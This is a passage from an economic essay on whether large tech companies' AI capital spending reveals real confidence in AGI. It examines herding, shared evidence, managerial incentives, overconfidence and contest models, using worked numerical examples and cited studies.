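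Unlike these five companies, the hyperscalers choose how much to spend, and the review explains that cascades usually disappear when people can choose any amount. Company 3 would be 72% confident after favorable research and 53% confident after unfavorable research, so it could build more in the first case and reveal what it had found. The size of a hyperscaler's budget may therefore contain information that the decision to build doesn't. But to infer a company's confidence from its budget, an outsider would still have to know how that company's confidence affects its spending.

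The hyperscalers also revise their plans every quarter, after seeing what their data centers earn. Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. In the example, one piece of bad public news, as reliable as a single company's research, would be enough to make company 3 consider its own findings again. A cascade that began with a couple of lucky guesses in 2023 would probably have broken by now, unless most of the news since then had been good. In that case, the companies would have had decent reasons to build anyway.

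This reassurance applies to beliefs about demand. Quarterly revenue is much weaker evidence about whether AGI is near, so executives who pick up the belief that it is from each other could hold it for years before any results showed they were wrong.

### Failing together

Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their reputation in the labor market can rationally ignore what they know and mimic others. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarizes the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Under this assumption, agreeing with another manager is a sign of ability.

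For example, suppose half of all managers are able. The able managers all get the same signal about an investment, and that signal is right 80% of the time. The others' signals are no better than a coin toss. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The table shows the probability an observer would give to the second of two managers being able, if the observer assumes that both followed their own signals.

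| Choices | If the investment succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 65% | 46% |
| Only the second invests | 53% | 13% |
| Only the first invests | 13% | 53% |

A manager who fails alone loses most of their reputation but keeps most of it if others fail too. Suppose the first manager has invested on a favorable signal and the second gets an unfavorable one. The two signals cancel out, so success and failure are equally likely. The second manager can expect a rating of about 56% from investing, compared with 33% from staying out, so they invest against their own signal. Once observers realize this, they should stop drawing conclusions from the second manager's choice, and so should anyone trying to infer what that manager believes.

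Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this kind of herding doesn't require able managers to have correlated signals, so it could be more common than the original model suggested. But *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* argues that people with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. If so, famous chief executives should be less prone to herding than most managers.

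### Similar budgets without copying

The companies could also reach similar budgets because they have seen the same evidence. They read the same published results on scaling, and according to Futurum Group, they all said in early 2026 that supply, not demand, was limiting their sales. Three of the five also share a customer, Anthropic, which has promised large minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so their budgets partly depend on Anthropic's forecast of its own growth.

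Shared evidence reduces the number of independent judgments even if nobody copies anybody. If *n* companies make equally accurate estimates of future AI revenue, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For five companies, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judgments |
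|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the companies' judgments had a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred of them would provide less evidence than two independent judgments. Nobody has measured the correlation for the hyperscalers, but they share so much evidence that it is unlikely to be close to zero. That evidence may be very good, but an outsider who has read the scaling results and then treats each company's budget as confirmation of them is counting the same evidence several times.

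Another innocent explanation is that the companies' investments are strategic complements, meaning each company's capacity is worth more when the others' capacity grows. Suppose a data center costs 100 and earns 90 if only one company builds, but two data centers earn 110 each, perhaps because a larger industry attracts more software developers and chip suppliers. Each company then builds if it expects the other to, without becoming any more optimistic about AI. But a rival's data centers may also make a company's own capacity worth less by pushing down the price of computing power. Companies may also match each other's spending because they are competing for a few dominant positions, as in the model in *The AI investment race* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026).

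### Evidence from other industries

Bustamante and Frésard (2021), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, tried to separate companies' influence on each other from their responses to the same evidence. In their sample of more than 6,000 public companies from 1996 to 2011, the correlation between a company's investment and that of its competitors was 0.35 to 0.40. Companies reacting to the same news could explain this, so Bustamante and Frésard looked for changes in competitors' investment that came from information the company itself didn't have.

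In one example, two furniture makers compete, one in Austin and one in Boston. The Boston company tends to invest more when unrelated companies in Boston, such as shoe manufacturers, invest more, probably because local businesses share knowledge. The Austin company doesn't have that local knowledge, so if it also invests more, it is probably responding to its competitor.

In the paper's 2017 version, a typical rise of one standard deviation in competitors' investment led a company to raise its own by about 10% of the average. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the competitors with random unrelated companies from the same cities. It was no stronger where chief executives' pay seemed to depend on performance relative to competitors, which is some evidence against reputational herding. It also appeared in markets where one company's expansion hurts the others, so strategic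 complements can't be the whole explanation. Bustamante and Frésard conclude that companies learn about demand from what their competitors do.

The effect appeared only in companies smaller than their competitors, and mainly in concentrated industries. The hyperscalers' industry is concentrated, but most of them are too big to be typical followers. Oracle, the smallest spender of the five, fits the pattern best.

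Companies also seem to learn from share prices. *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Foucault and Frésard, 2014) found that when competitors' valuations were one standard deviation higher, a company's investment was 5.9 percentage points higher, or about 15% of the average level. Companies responded strongly to competitors' valuations while private, and much less once they had their own share price to learn from. This suggests that companies' investment could rise and fall together because they are all watching the same stock market, though the study doesn't try to measure the effect of competitors' investment. However, *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* (2018) finds that companies invest less when industry leaders' share prices rise.

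No study has yet isolated herding in AI capital spending. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, but it measures whether companies follow competitors in hiring people with AI skills. Followers that could use those skills attracted about $630,000 more in capital, far too little to motivate building a data center. A randomized European experiment by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues provides better evidence that companies respond to each other, but it covered companies that use AI, not those that build the infrastructure.

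Studying the hyperscalers in the same way would be hard. There are only five of them, with a few years of relevant data. The method that worked for furniture makers also needs information that one company has and the others can't see. Amazon and Microsoft are both in the Seattle area, and Alphabet and Meta are both in Silicon Valley, so each pair may have access to much of the same local information.

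### What Apple's low spending shows

Apple is the most prominent company that hasn't joined the surge in AI spending. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares capex with revenue at the "Magnificent Seven", a group of leading technology companies that includes Apple and every hyperscaler except Oracle. It describes Apple as a notable exception, with a cautious AI strategy and no comparable jump in capex.

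A company that breaks from the crowd can reveal much more than another that follows it. In the cascade example, a sixth company with ordinary research would build regardless of what its research showed, so the outsider's estimate of success would stay at 63%. A company whose research was right 70% of the time would trust that research over the crowd. If it stayed out, the outsider's estimate should fall to 42%, and if it built, rise to 80%. Its decision to build would be informative because it would have stayed out if its research had been unfavorable.

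However, this assumes that all the companies would earn the same from a data center. Apple mainly sells devices and doesn't rent out servers, so a data center that would be profitable for Microsoft might not be for Apple. Apple's leaders could even expect AGI soon and plan to buy it from somebody else. Apple's low capex is therefore weak evidence that they doubt AGI.

Apple's shares fell in June 2025 after investors found its AI announcements disappointing, but Yu and colleagues note that the shares held up better than several AI-linked stocks when investors worried about a bubble around the end of the year. The pressure to conform is evidently not so strong that investors consistently punish a large technology company for staying out of the heavy spending on AI.

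A hyperscaler that cut its budget while the others raised theirs would be a more informative dissenter, because its costs and customers would be similar to theirs. None did so in 2026. Microsoft came closest when it forecast slower growth, but it later reversed that forecast, citing a shortage of capacity. This suggests that it was responding to its own customers, though a company following its rivals would probably have given the same explanation.

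### How to tell copying from shared evidence

An outsider could learn more from how budgets respond to particular events than from how similar they are.

| Event | If the companies copy each other | If they respond to shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rival raises its budget for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a tax break | The others raise theirs | The others barely react |
| One company's own orders weaken while its rivals keep spending | It keeps spending too | It cuts back somewhat |
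| Modest bad news about AI demand becomes public | Little changes, or everyone reverses at once | All of them trim their plans |

These tests aren't perfect. A company might match a rival's tax-funded expansion because the two investments are complements, or keep spending through a weak quarter because it has already signed the contracts.

Internal forecasts would be more revealing, especially if they were dated. A company that was learning from its rivals would raise its forecast of AI revenue after they announced their budgets. If its managers were copying rivals to protect their own reputations, they would raise spending but not the forecast. If the company was responding to evidence its rivals also had, it would raise its forecast when the evidence appeared, whether or not a rival had increased its spending.

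## Do the spending decisions reflect shareholders' interests and sound judgement?

Premise 3 of the argument from spending is that the people who make the spending decisions are trying to make money for shareholders and judge the odds soundly. But executives may want things that shareholders don't, such as a bigger company, or they may sincerely overrate their own projects. Both problems lead to heavy investment when cash is plentiful, as it was at most of the hyperscalers when the AI boom began. An outsider could easily mistake that investment for a sign of well-founded belief in AI.

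### Cash that managers would rather keep

Jensen (1986) explained in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers and shareholders often conflict over spare cash. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value (NPV). The accounting measure used so far differs because it subtracts all capital spending, including spending on projects with a negative NPV.

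Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion and it has good projects that would cost $40 billion. Its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is $60 billion. If its managers also spend that $60 billion on bad projects, the accounting measure of free cash flow falls to zero, but the shareholders are worse off.

Shareholders would want the $60 billion as dividends or share buybacks. But managers have reasons to keep it. A larger company gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior jobs for the people below them. If managers pay the money out and need more later, they also have to persuade investors to provide it.

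Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought in enormous amounts of cash even as the industry needed less capacity. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration, although by some estimates each dollar spent on it yielded oil worth only 60 to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they didn't understand. Exxon bought an office equipment maker, and Mobil bought a retailer.

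Like the oil companies, Alphabet and Meta had far more cash than their existing businesses needed, in their case from advertising. But Jensen thought companies with poor growth prospects were the most tempted to waste money. The oil companies were expanding an industry that had to shrink, while the cloud companies can't keep up with their orders. So the theory fits Meta, which doesn't have a large cloud business, better than it fits Microsoft or Amazon.

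### Founders with more votes than shares

Shareholders who dislike how managers spend their money can normally vote for new directors, or sell to a buyer who will replace the managers. Jensen gave takeovers much of the credit for reducing waste in the oil industry. Neither remedy is much use at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold similar shares. If a founder owned 13% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founder would have about 60% of the votes.

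Meta is also creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). When analysts asked Zuckerberg in April 2026 about the return on Meta's spending, he called it "a very technical question" (The Next Web, 2026). If shareholders could dismiss him, he might have felt more pressure to give a number.

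To see how much this matters, take the investment that costs 100 and returns 400 or 20, this time in billions of dollars. Someone who owns 13% of the company and cares only about money has the same 21% threshold as someone who owns all of it, because their gains and losses shrink in proportion. But building may also bring the decision maker private rewards, such as fame, influence or a place in history. The private reward that would cut the threshold from 21% to 10% is

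share owned × (80 − 380 × 10%) = share owned × 42

| Share of the company the decision maker owns | Private reward that cuts the threshold to 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | $42 billion |
| 13% | $5.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $42 million |

A founder would have to value leading in AI at $5.5 billion, which is a lot even for a billionaire. A hired chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would have to value it at only $42 million. So a founder's financial interests are much closer to other shareholders' than a hired chief executive's are, but the other shareholders can't remove a founder whose priorities differ from theirs.

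The founder gets these rewards for building the data center, even if it fails. If the glory comes only when AGI arrives, the spending still reveals some belief in AGI. Suppose success is worth twice as much to the founder as the money alone. The threshold then falls to 80/680, or about 12%, and it stays above zero however much the founder values glory.

Founder control can't explain the whole surge in spending. Microsoft and Amazon, which have no ten-vote shares, also raised their capex steeply in 2026.

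### Outside investors get a say

A company that funds its projects from its own profits doesn't have to convince anyone else that they are good. The hyperscalers are now losing that freedom. According to Index.vn, Alphabet stopped buying back its shares in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2015, and Meta paused its buybacks too. By October, both had negative free cash flow in the accounting sense. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they have been selling very long-term debt, including Meta bonds that run to 2065 and a 100-year Alphabet note.

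Meta will probably need a lot more money. The credit rating agency S&P expects it to run cash deficits of $71 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2028 (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending boom*). The total is $110 billion, and Meta reported $82 billion in cash and securities in October. S&P kept Meta's AA- rating but changed its outlook from stable to negative, partly because it is unclear when Meta's new AI products will earn more than they cost. Meta replied that its AI investments are already increasing engagement and improving returns for advertisers.

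Jensen saw debt as a way to discipline managers when a company borrows money and pays it out to shareholders, because the managers then have to use future profits to repay the debt and can't spend them on pet projects. The hyperscalers are keeping the money they borrow, which gives their managers more to spend. The need to keep persuading lenders could still restrain them.

Lenders have become somewhat more demanding. 凤凰网's *Meta出现13年来首次负现金流，AI为最大元凶* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Financial Times, describes a clear rise in the extra interest investors want on AI-related bonds. S&P has also downgraded Oracle, whose capex reached 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, up from 47% four years earlier.

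*Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026), a newsletter, reports that orders for Meta's bonds in spring 2026 came to several times the amount on sale. But Meta's lenders, like Alphabet's, can count on advertising profits for repayment. Selling new shares would be a stricter test of investors' confidence in the spending, since the buyers would bear part of any loss.

The need for outside money is also some evidence against the simplest version of Jensen's story. Managers who mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny would have stopped expanding when the cash ran out, but the hyperscalers kept going and now have to explain their spending to investors. They may expect the projects to be profitable, or they may just have found credit easy to get.

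### How share prices react

If managers are wasting money, their company's share price should fall when they announce more spending. Jensen cites a study which found that, between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced larger exploration budgets and rise when they announced cuts. The pattern was the reverse at ordinary industrial companies.

The reactions to AI spending in 2026 don't fit either pattern neatly. The table draws on Phillips, Estrada, *Same Capex, Different Denominators* and another newsletter, ARPU's *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx*.

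| Month in 2026 | Company | News | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Meta | Higher capex guidance | Down about 9% |
| April | Alphabet | Higher capex guidance | Up |
| July | Alphabet | Higher capex guidance, negative free cash flow | Down 6% |
| July | Microsoft | Similar investment plans, positive free cash flow | Up 15% |
| October | Meta | Higher minimum for capex, negative free cash flow | Down 7% |
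| October | Alphabet | Second quarter of negative free cash flow | Worst day on record |

Investors seem to accept heavy spending when they can see where the revenue will come from. In April, Alphabet had a large backlog of signed cloud contracts, while Meta was asking investors to trust that better AI would eventually pay off. But the companies announced their spending alongside other earnings news, which may also have affected how investors reacted. Alphabet's October results, for example, showed slower growth in its search business.

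*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, tries to separate the effect of capex guidance from that of earnings by controlling for whether earnings beat analysts' forecasts. It covers five very large US technology companies from 2019 to 2025. Returns were higher when companies cut their capex guidance than when the guidance was flat or unclear. Increases had no robust effect, and neither did describing the spending as AI-related. The sample contains at most 140 quarterly announcements, and probably only a small share of them were cuts, so this is weak evidence that shareholders wanted less spending.

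Studies of ordinary companies that adopt AI have larger samples. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck) examined 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. On average, the companies' shares lost a statistically significant but tiny 0.176% over three days. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025), a smaller study of FTSE 100 companies in the UK, found more negative returns at larger companies. We can't infer much from either study about companies that build data centers for others.

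Even a clear fall in the share price wouldn't reveal why the executives wanted to spend. Suppose investors think the investment that costs 100 has a 15% chance of success. They expect it to lose 23, so the company's value falls by 23 when it announces the plan. The chief executive might agree with them about the odds but want to run a bigger company, or might think the chance of success is 40% and expect the investment to gain 72. The share price falls by the same amount in both cases, and the chief executive could be right about the odds in the second.

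Over longer periods, companies that invest the most tend to have weaker share returns, according to research cited by the asset manager SEI. Waste or overconfidence could explain this, but so could cheap finance. Companies invest more when investors are willing to accept low returns, and those investors then get low returns even if nobody has made a mistake.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout? (2026)* points out that some cloud spending is defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers. This spending can still earn shareholders very little. Managers who want to preserve the size of their company would find it more attractive than shareholders would.

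### Executives who overrate their own projects

The second possibility is that executives are trying to make money for shareholders but are too optimistic. This is hard to study because researchers need a measure of overconfidence that doesn't depend on how the investments turn out. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) based such a measure on how chief executives handle their own stock options.

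An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $30 and the shares trade at $50, the executive can make $20 a share, or 67% of the fixed price, by exercising the option. Most executives should take a profit like this fairly early, because their careers and much of their wealth already depend on the company and they can't sell the options. An executive who keeps holding the option probably expects the shares to do unusually well.

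Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. For their main measure, they classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they had exercised none of an option package that was at least 67% in profit by its fifth year. Of the 113 who had the opportunity to do this, 58 did. Their second measure was whether a chief executive had ever held an option until its final year, and their third was whether he or she regularly bought more of the company's shares.

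If the late exercisers knew something that investors didn't, waiting should have paid off, but they beat the S&P 500 only about 46% of the time. They also tended to delay exercising repeatedly, which looks more like a personality trait than a response to good news.

The study then covers how overconfidence affects investment. Suppose a company's existing business is worth 100. It can invest another 100 in a project that will return 95, but its chief executive thinks the project will return 104. If the company has the cash, the chief executive goes ahead, expecting to gain 4. If it has to sell shares to raise the 100, investors expect the company to be worth 195 and demand 51.3% of it. The chief executive expects it to be worth 204, which would make the old shareholders' remaining 48.7% worth about 99. That is less than the 100 they have now, so the chief executive turns the project down.

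Overconfident executives should therefore spend more when their company has more cash, and the data support this. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies with an overconfident chief executive raised investment by about 23 cents more than other companies did. The effect was just as large for late exercisers who had lost money by waiting, and so clearly hadn't been acting on good inside information. The second measure gave a difference of 18 cents, but that result isn't statistically significant under the stricter method of calculating standard errors.

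It's harder to apply these results to the hyperscalers. When Malmendier and Tate sorted companies by how much they depended on selling shares, they found a significant effect only in the most dependent fifth. In their model, an overconfident executive with plenty of cash and borrowing capacity invests too much regardless of this year's cash flow, so their test would miss the overinvestment. Until recently, most of the hyperscalers had plenty of both. The option measure wouldn't work well for Zuckerberg either, since he has to keep his shares to keep his votes.

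More recently, Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, used the tone of companies' earnings calls to measure optimism about AI. They find that the growth in capital spending and research among US public companies came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This fits the idea that optimism drives investment. But executives who have decided to spend billions on AI also have good reason to sound positive about it, and the measure doesn't show whether their optimism is excessive.

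Self-interest and overconfidence need different remedies. Paying executives in shares gives them a reason to care about shareholders' returns, which should reduce self-interested spending. It doesn't correct overconfidence, because overconfident executives believe they are already making shareholders richer. How executives invest their own money could help outsiders tell the two apart. An executive who doubts that a data center will be profitable has little reason to buy more of the company's shares, while an overconfident one may be eager to.

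### Forecasts that are too precise

Executives can also be overconfident without being too optimistic. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the next year, which the Duke survey collected from finance chiefs between 2001 and 2011. Along with a best guess, the finance chiefs gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, but based on past returns, they should have been about 42 points wide.

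*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same survey, found that the finance chiefs' best guesses were right on average. They were too sure of those guesses, although they gave wider ranges after a miss.

A forecast range that is too narrow can make a risky project look safe. Suppose a data center has to bring in 100 to break even, and a finance chief's best guess is 110. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and the 80% range is 14.5 wide, the chance of a loss is only 4%. If the correct range is 42 wide, the chance is 27%. A company that thought it faced the smaller risk would probably be willing to borrow more.

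Finance chiefs who gave narrow forecast ranges for the stock market also did so for their own companies' projects, and their companies invested more and used more debt. Investment rose in the years after such a finance chief took office. Ben-David and colleagues do not call this a causal effect, since a company that plans to expand may look for a confident finance chief.

Executives' forecasts of AGI could be overprecise too. If executives underestimate their uncertainty about AGI as much as these finance chiefs did about the stock market, one who gives a three-year window for its arrival should give a window of almost nine years. This is speculative, because forecasting a technology is very different from forecasting next year's share prices. But finance chiefs get feedback on their stock market forecasts every year, while nobody has had feedback on when AGI will arrive.

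### Useful overconfidence and excessive caution

Overconfidence can also be good for shareholders. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied US companies from 1993 to 2003. Overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. Their companies obtained more patents, and more citations to those patents, even compared with companies that spent the same amount on research. This held only in innovative industries, and AI is certainly one. If these executives were wasting money on a large scale, one would expect their companies to have lower sales, profitability or market value relative to assets. An earlier version of the paper reports no such association.

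The likely explanation is that most managers are too cautious. A shareholder who owns hundreds of companies can survive the failure of one project, but the executive responsible for it may lose their job, their reputation and much of their savings. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral shareholder would accept a 21% chance of success, while a manager who risked most of their wealth might want 47%. If the true chance is 30%, a cautious manager with sound judgment would turn down an investment that shareholders should want, while an overconfident manager who thought the chance was 50% would make it.

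Pressure for short-term results can also hold spending back. Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Gil Luria summed up shareholders' mood in February 2026 as "you're investing all our money". Jensen might have sympathized, but investors who want their cash back this year may also reject projects that would have paid off in five years.

How much this pressure restrains AI spending depends on which results investors watch. If a company pays $60 billion in cash for servers that last six years, its free cash flow falls by $60 billion at once, but its reported profit falls by only about $10 billion a year. Executives who worried mainly about reported profit could therefore keep buying servers for some time before the spending hurt them. The investors who sold Alphabet's and Meta's shares in 2026 were apparently focused more on cash.

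The table applies these possibilities to the same investment. It uses the thresholds from the earlier examples, including 10% for an executive who gets a private reward from building.

| Executive | Chance the evidence supports | Chance the executive believes | Executive's threshold | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judgment, shareholders' interests | 30% | 30% | 21% | Yes |
| Self-interested | 15% | 15% | 10% | Yes |
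| Overconfident | 15% | 40% | 21% | Yes |
| Cautious | 30% | 30% | 47% | No |
| Cautious and overconfident | 30% | 50% | 47% | Yes |

An outsider who sees the company build will usually infer that its chief executive gives success at least a 21% chance. That inference is wrong for the self-interested executive, whose spending overstates their belief. The overconfident executive does hold the belief, but it isn't good evidence about AI. The cautious executive looks like a skeptic but is as confident as the first executive in the table.

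### How optimists come to run AI companies

Even if most executives have sound judgment, the ones who make the largest AI investments may not be typical. Suppose several companies want to buy the same data center site, which is worth $100 million to any of them. Each company estimates its value with an average error of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million. The company with the highest estimate will tend to win the site, and its estimate will usually be too high:

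| Number of companies | Average of the highest estimate, $ millions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 5 | 123 |
| 20 | 137 |

Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced bidders protect themselves by offering less than they think the site is worth. If some bidders don't, the sites, chips and researchers will go disproportionately to the companies that overestimate AI the most. An outsider who looks only at the winning bids will then think companies are generally too optimistic, even though no company in this example tends to be.

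Promotion may select for overconfidence in a similar way. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job, while other managers end up in the middle ranks. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 managers are overconfident and each makes one big bet with even odds. About ten will fail and lose their jobs. The other ten will have the best results in the company, and the next chief executive will probably be one of them.

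Someone who bet on scaling in 2020 and became a leader in AI was right about something that many experts doubted, which is a reason to take their next forecast more seriously. But that is only one success, and people who were equally confident about technologies that failed are no longer in a position to spend billions.

Selection for belief in AGI is probably stronger at OpenAI and Anthropic than at the hyperscalers. People who founded or joined a company to build AGI were likely to believe in it already, so their enthusiasm provides little new information. Amazon and Microsoft were the largest cloud companies well before the current boom, and their boards didn't choose leaders for their views on AGI. But a list of the largest AI spenders still leaves out executives who saw much of the same evidence and decided to spend less.

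## How unlikely can success be for a large investment still to pay?

An executive with sound judgment who thinks AGI is unlikely may still want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it if the potential payoff is big enough or if not investing would badly damage the company.

### A contest for one prize

Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) introduced a model of competitors who spend money to win a prize that only one of them can have. Their spending works like buying lottery tickets, so a competitor who accounts for a third of the total has a one-third chance of winning.

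Suppose *n* equal companies compete for a prize worth *V*, such as being the only company with AGI. The prize may turn out to be impossible to reach, and exists only with probability *q*. If one company spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, that company's expected profit is

*qV* × *x*/*X* − *x*

Each company keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *qV*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Because the companies are equal, *X* = *nx*, and so each spends

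*x* = *qV*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

If five companies compete for a $20 trillion prize that has a 10% chance of existing, each spends $320 billion. Each has a one in five chance of winning the prize if it exists, so its overall chance of winning is 2%. The bet is still good on average, because 2% of $20 trillion is $400 billion. The threshold belief for spending $320 billion is 1.6%.

The $20 trillion is the discounted value of all the winner's future profits. At a required return of 10%, it is equivalent to a profit of $2 trillion a year forever, nearly eight times what Nvidia earns at its latest quarterly rate. That is enormous, but perhaps not absurd for the only company with AGI.

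Actual spending is of a similar size. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five hyperscalers will spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. If capex had stayed at its 2022 level, they would have spent $620 billion, so the increase is about $366 billion per company. In the contest model, this implies a *qV* of about $2.3 trillion, but many combinations of *q* and *V* give that product.

| Value of the prize | Chance that it exists | Each company's chance of winning |
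|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 46% | 9% |
| $20 trillion | 11% | 2% |
| $100 trillion | 2% | 0.5% |

An executive can justify almost any budget, even when success is unlikely, by imagining a large enough payoff. That is a reason to distrust the argument when nobody has tried to estimate the payoff.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the companies are risk neutral. If a company worth $3 trillion had logarithmic utility instead, it would need a 5% chance of winning to spend $320 billion, so it wouldn't make this bet at 2%. The model also assumes that the companies choose their budgets at the same time, agree about *q*, can't change it by spending more, and get nothing back if they lose. The table shows each company's spending under different assumptions, with *q* still at 10% and the prize at $20 trillion.

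| Assumption | Each company spends, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 320 |
| Two companies instead of five | 500 |
| Ten companies | 180 |
| Doubling its spending multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 1.4 instead of 2 | 160 |
| Doubling its spending multiplies those odds by 2.4 | 400 |
| Every company recovers half its spending, win or lose | 640 |

As more companies compete, each spends less but total spending rises. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) puts the total for *n* companies at (*n* − 1)/*n* of the expected prize, or 80% for five companies. If chips and electricity are scarce, costs could rise with the square of the capacity a company buys, which would halve that share.

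Whether a large investment pays also depends heavily on how much spending raises the odds of success. A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that five companies would compete away their entire expected profit in the 2.4 case. Nobody knows which case fits AI, where a better research idea might help a company more than a bigger data center.

The last row is probably the most relevant to data centers, which can serve other customers if AGI doesn't arrive. If companies expect to recover half their money, spending of $320 billion implies that *q* is only 5%.

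### When rivalry leads to too much investment

In Tullock's contest, spending affects only who wins. If the five companies agreed to spend a dollar each, one of them would still get the prize, and together they would save almost $1.6 trillion. But in AI, more computing power and research may make success more likely or bring it sooner. Around 1980, economists began to model this kind of competition as a patent race, in which the first company to make a discovery gets the reward.

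Suppose a research project costs 100 and has a 40% chance of making a discovery worth 400. Each company can run one project, and the projects succeed or fail independently. If several succeed, the first company to finish gets the 400, and each successful company is equally likely to be first.

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value the last project adds | Expected winnings of each company |
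|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 64% | 96 | 128 |
| 3 | 78% | 58 | 105 |
| 4 | 87% | 35 | 87 |

Companies join as long as they expect to win more than 100, so three join. But the second and third projects add less than they cost, because some of the prizes they win would otherwise have gone to another company. One company alone would expect a profit of 60, while three expect a combined profit of only 14.

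Society could still benefit from a fourth project. Suppose the discovery is worth 1,200 to everyone, including customers, and the winner keeps only 400 of it. A fourth project would then add about 104, slightly more than it costs, but no fourth company would want to run it. If AI companies keep only a small share of the value they create, they could be investing too much for their shareholders' good but too little for everyone else's. The calculation would change if the race created dangers that the companies didn't have to pay for.

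The original models also let companies choose how hard to compete. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that companies pay for their research up front. He found that each company invests less when it has more rivals, but the discovery still tends to come sooner. For a given number of companies, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores how much its work duplicates the others'.

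Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that companies keep paying until one of them wins. Each company then spends faster when it has more rivals, because competition makes staying in the race less valuable and so increases the gain from winning now. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) compared competitive research with what would be best for society, and showed that research in a competitive market can be too fast or too slow.

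AI companies pay for buildings up front, but they pay for electricity, researchers and replacement chips as they go, so the theory doesn't settle whether a new rival should make them spend more or less. It does mean a company could raise its budget when a rival appears without becoming more confident that AGI is possible.

### Investing to protect an existing business

A company that stays out of Tullock's contest loses nothing. In practice, a company that hadn't invested in AI could lose customers if AI succeeded.

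Take the investment that costs 100 and returns 400 or 20, and suppose that staying out would cost the company 150 if AI succeeded. In that case, investing leaves it 300 better off instead of 150 worse off, a difference of 450. Failure still costs it 80. The investment is worth making when

450*p* > 80(1 − *p*), or *p* > 80/530 ≈ 15%

The threshold was 21% when staying out cost nothing. If staying out would cost 1,000, the threshold would drop to 6%, but only if the investment protects the business. A company that would lose the 150 even if it invested still has a threshold of 21%.

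Defensive spending can be worthwhile even if it never brings in new revenue. A search company might build a chatbot to keep customers who would otherwise switch to a rival's, and its sales would stay the same. An outsider who compared the chatbot's cost with the growth in sales would see no ordinary reason for the spending and might wrongly conclude that the company expected AGI.

Meta has a reason to worry about staying out of AI. Its apps depend on phones that run Apple's and Google's software. In 2021, Apple began letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them, which Meta said would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, suggests this history may explain why Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to own its chips, data centers and models. If a similar dependence on someone else's AI cost Meta $10 billion a year forever, avoiding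 it would be worth about $100 billion today at a required return of 10%. That is most of Meta's capex for 2026, and the benefit doesn't require AGI.

### Executives who reason this way

On July 23, 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might have built too many data centers by the following year. Pichai replied that for Alphabet, the danger of spending too little was "dramatically greater" than that of spending too much (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He explained that Alphabet could use any spare capacity across its other businesses.

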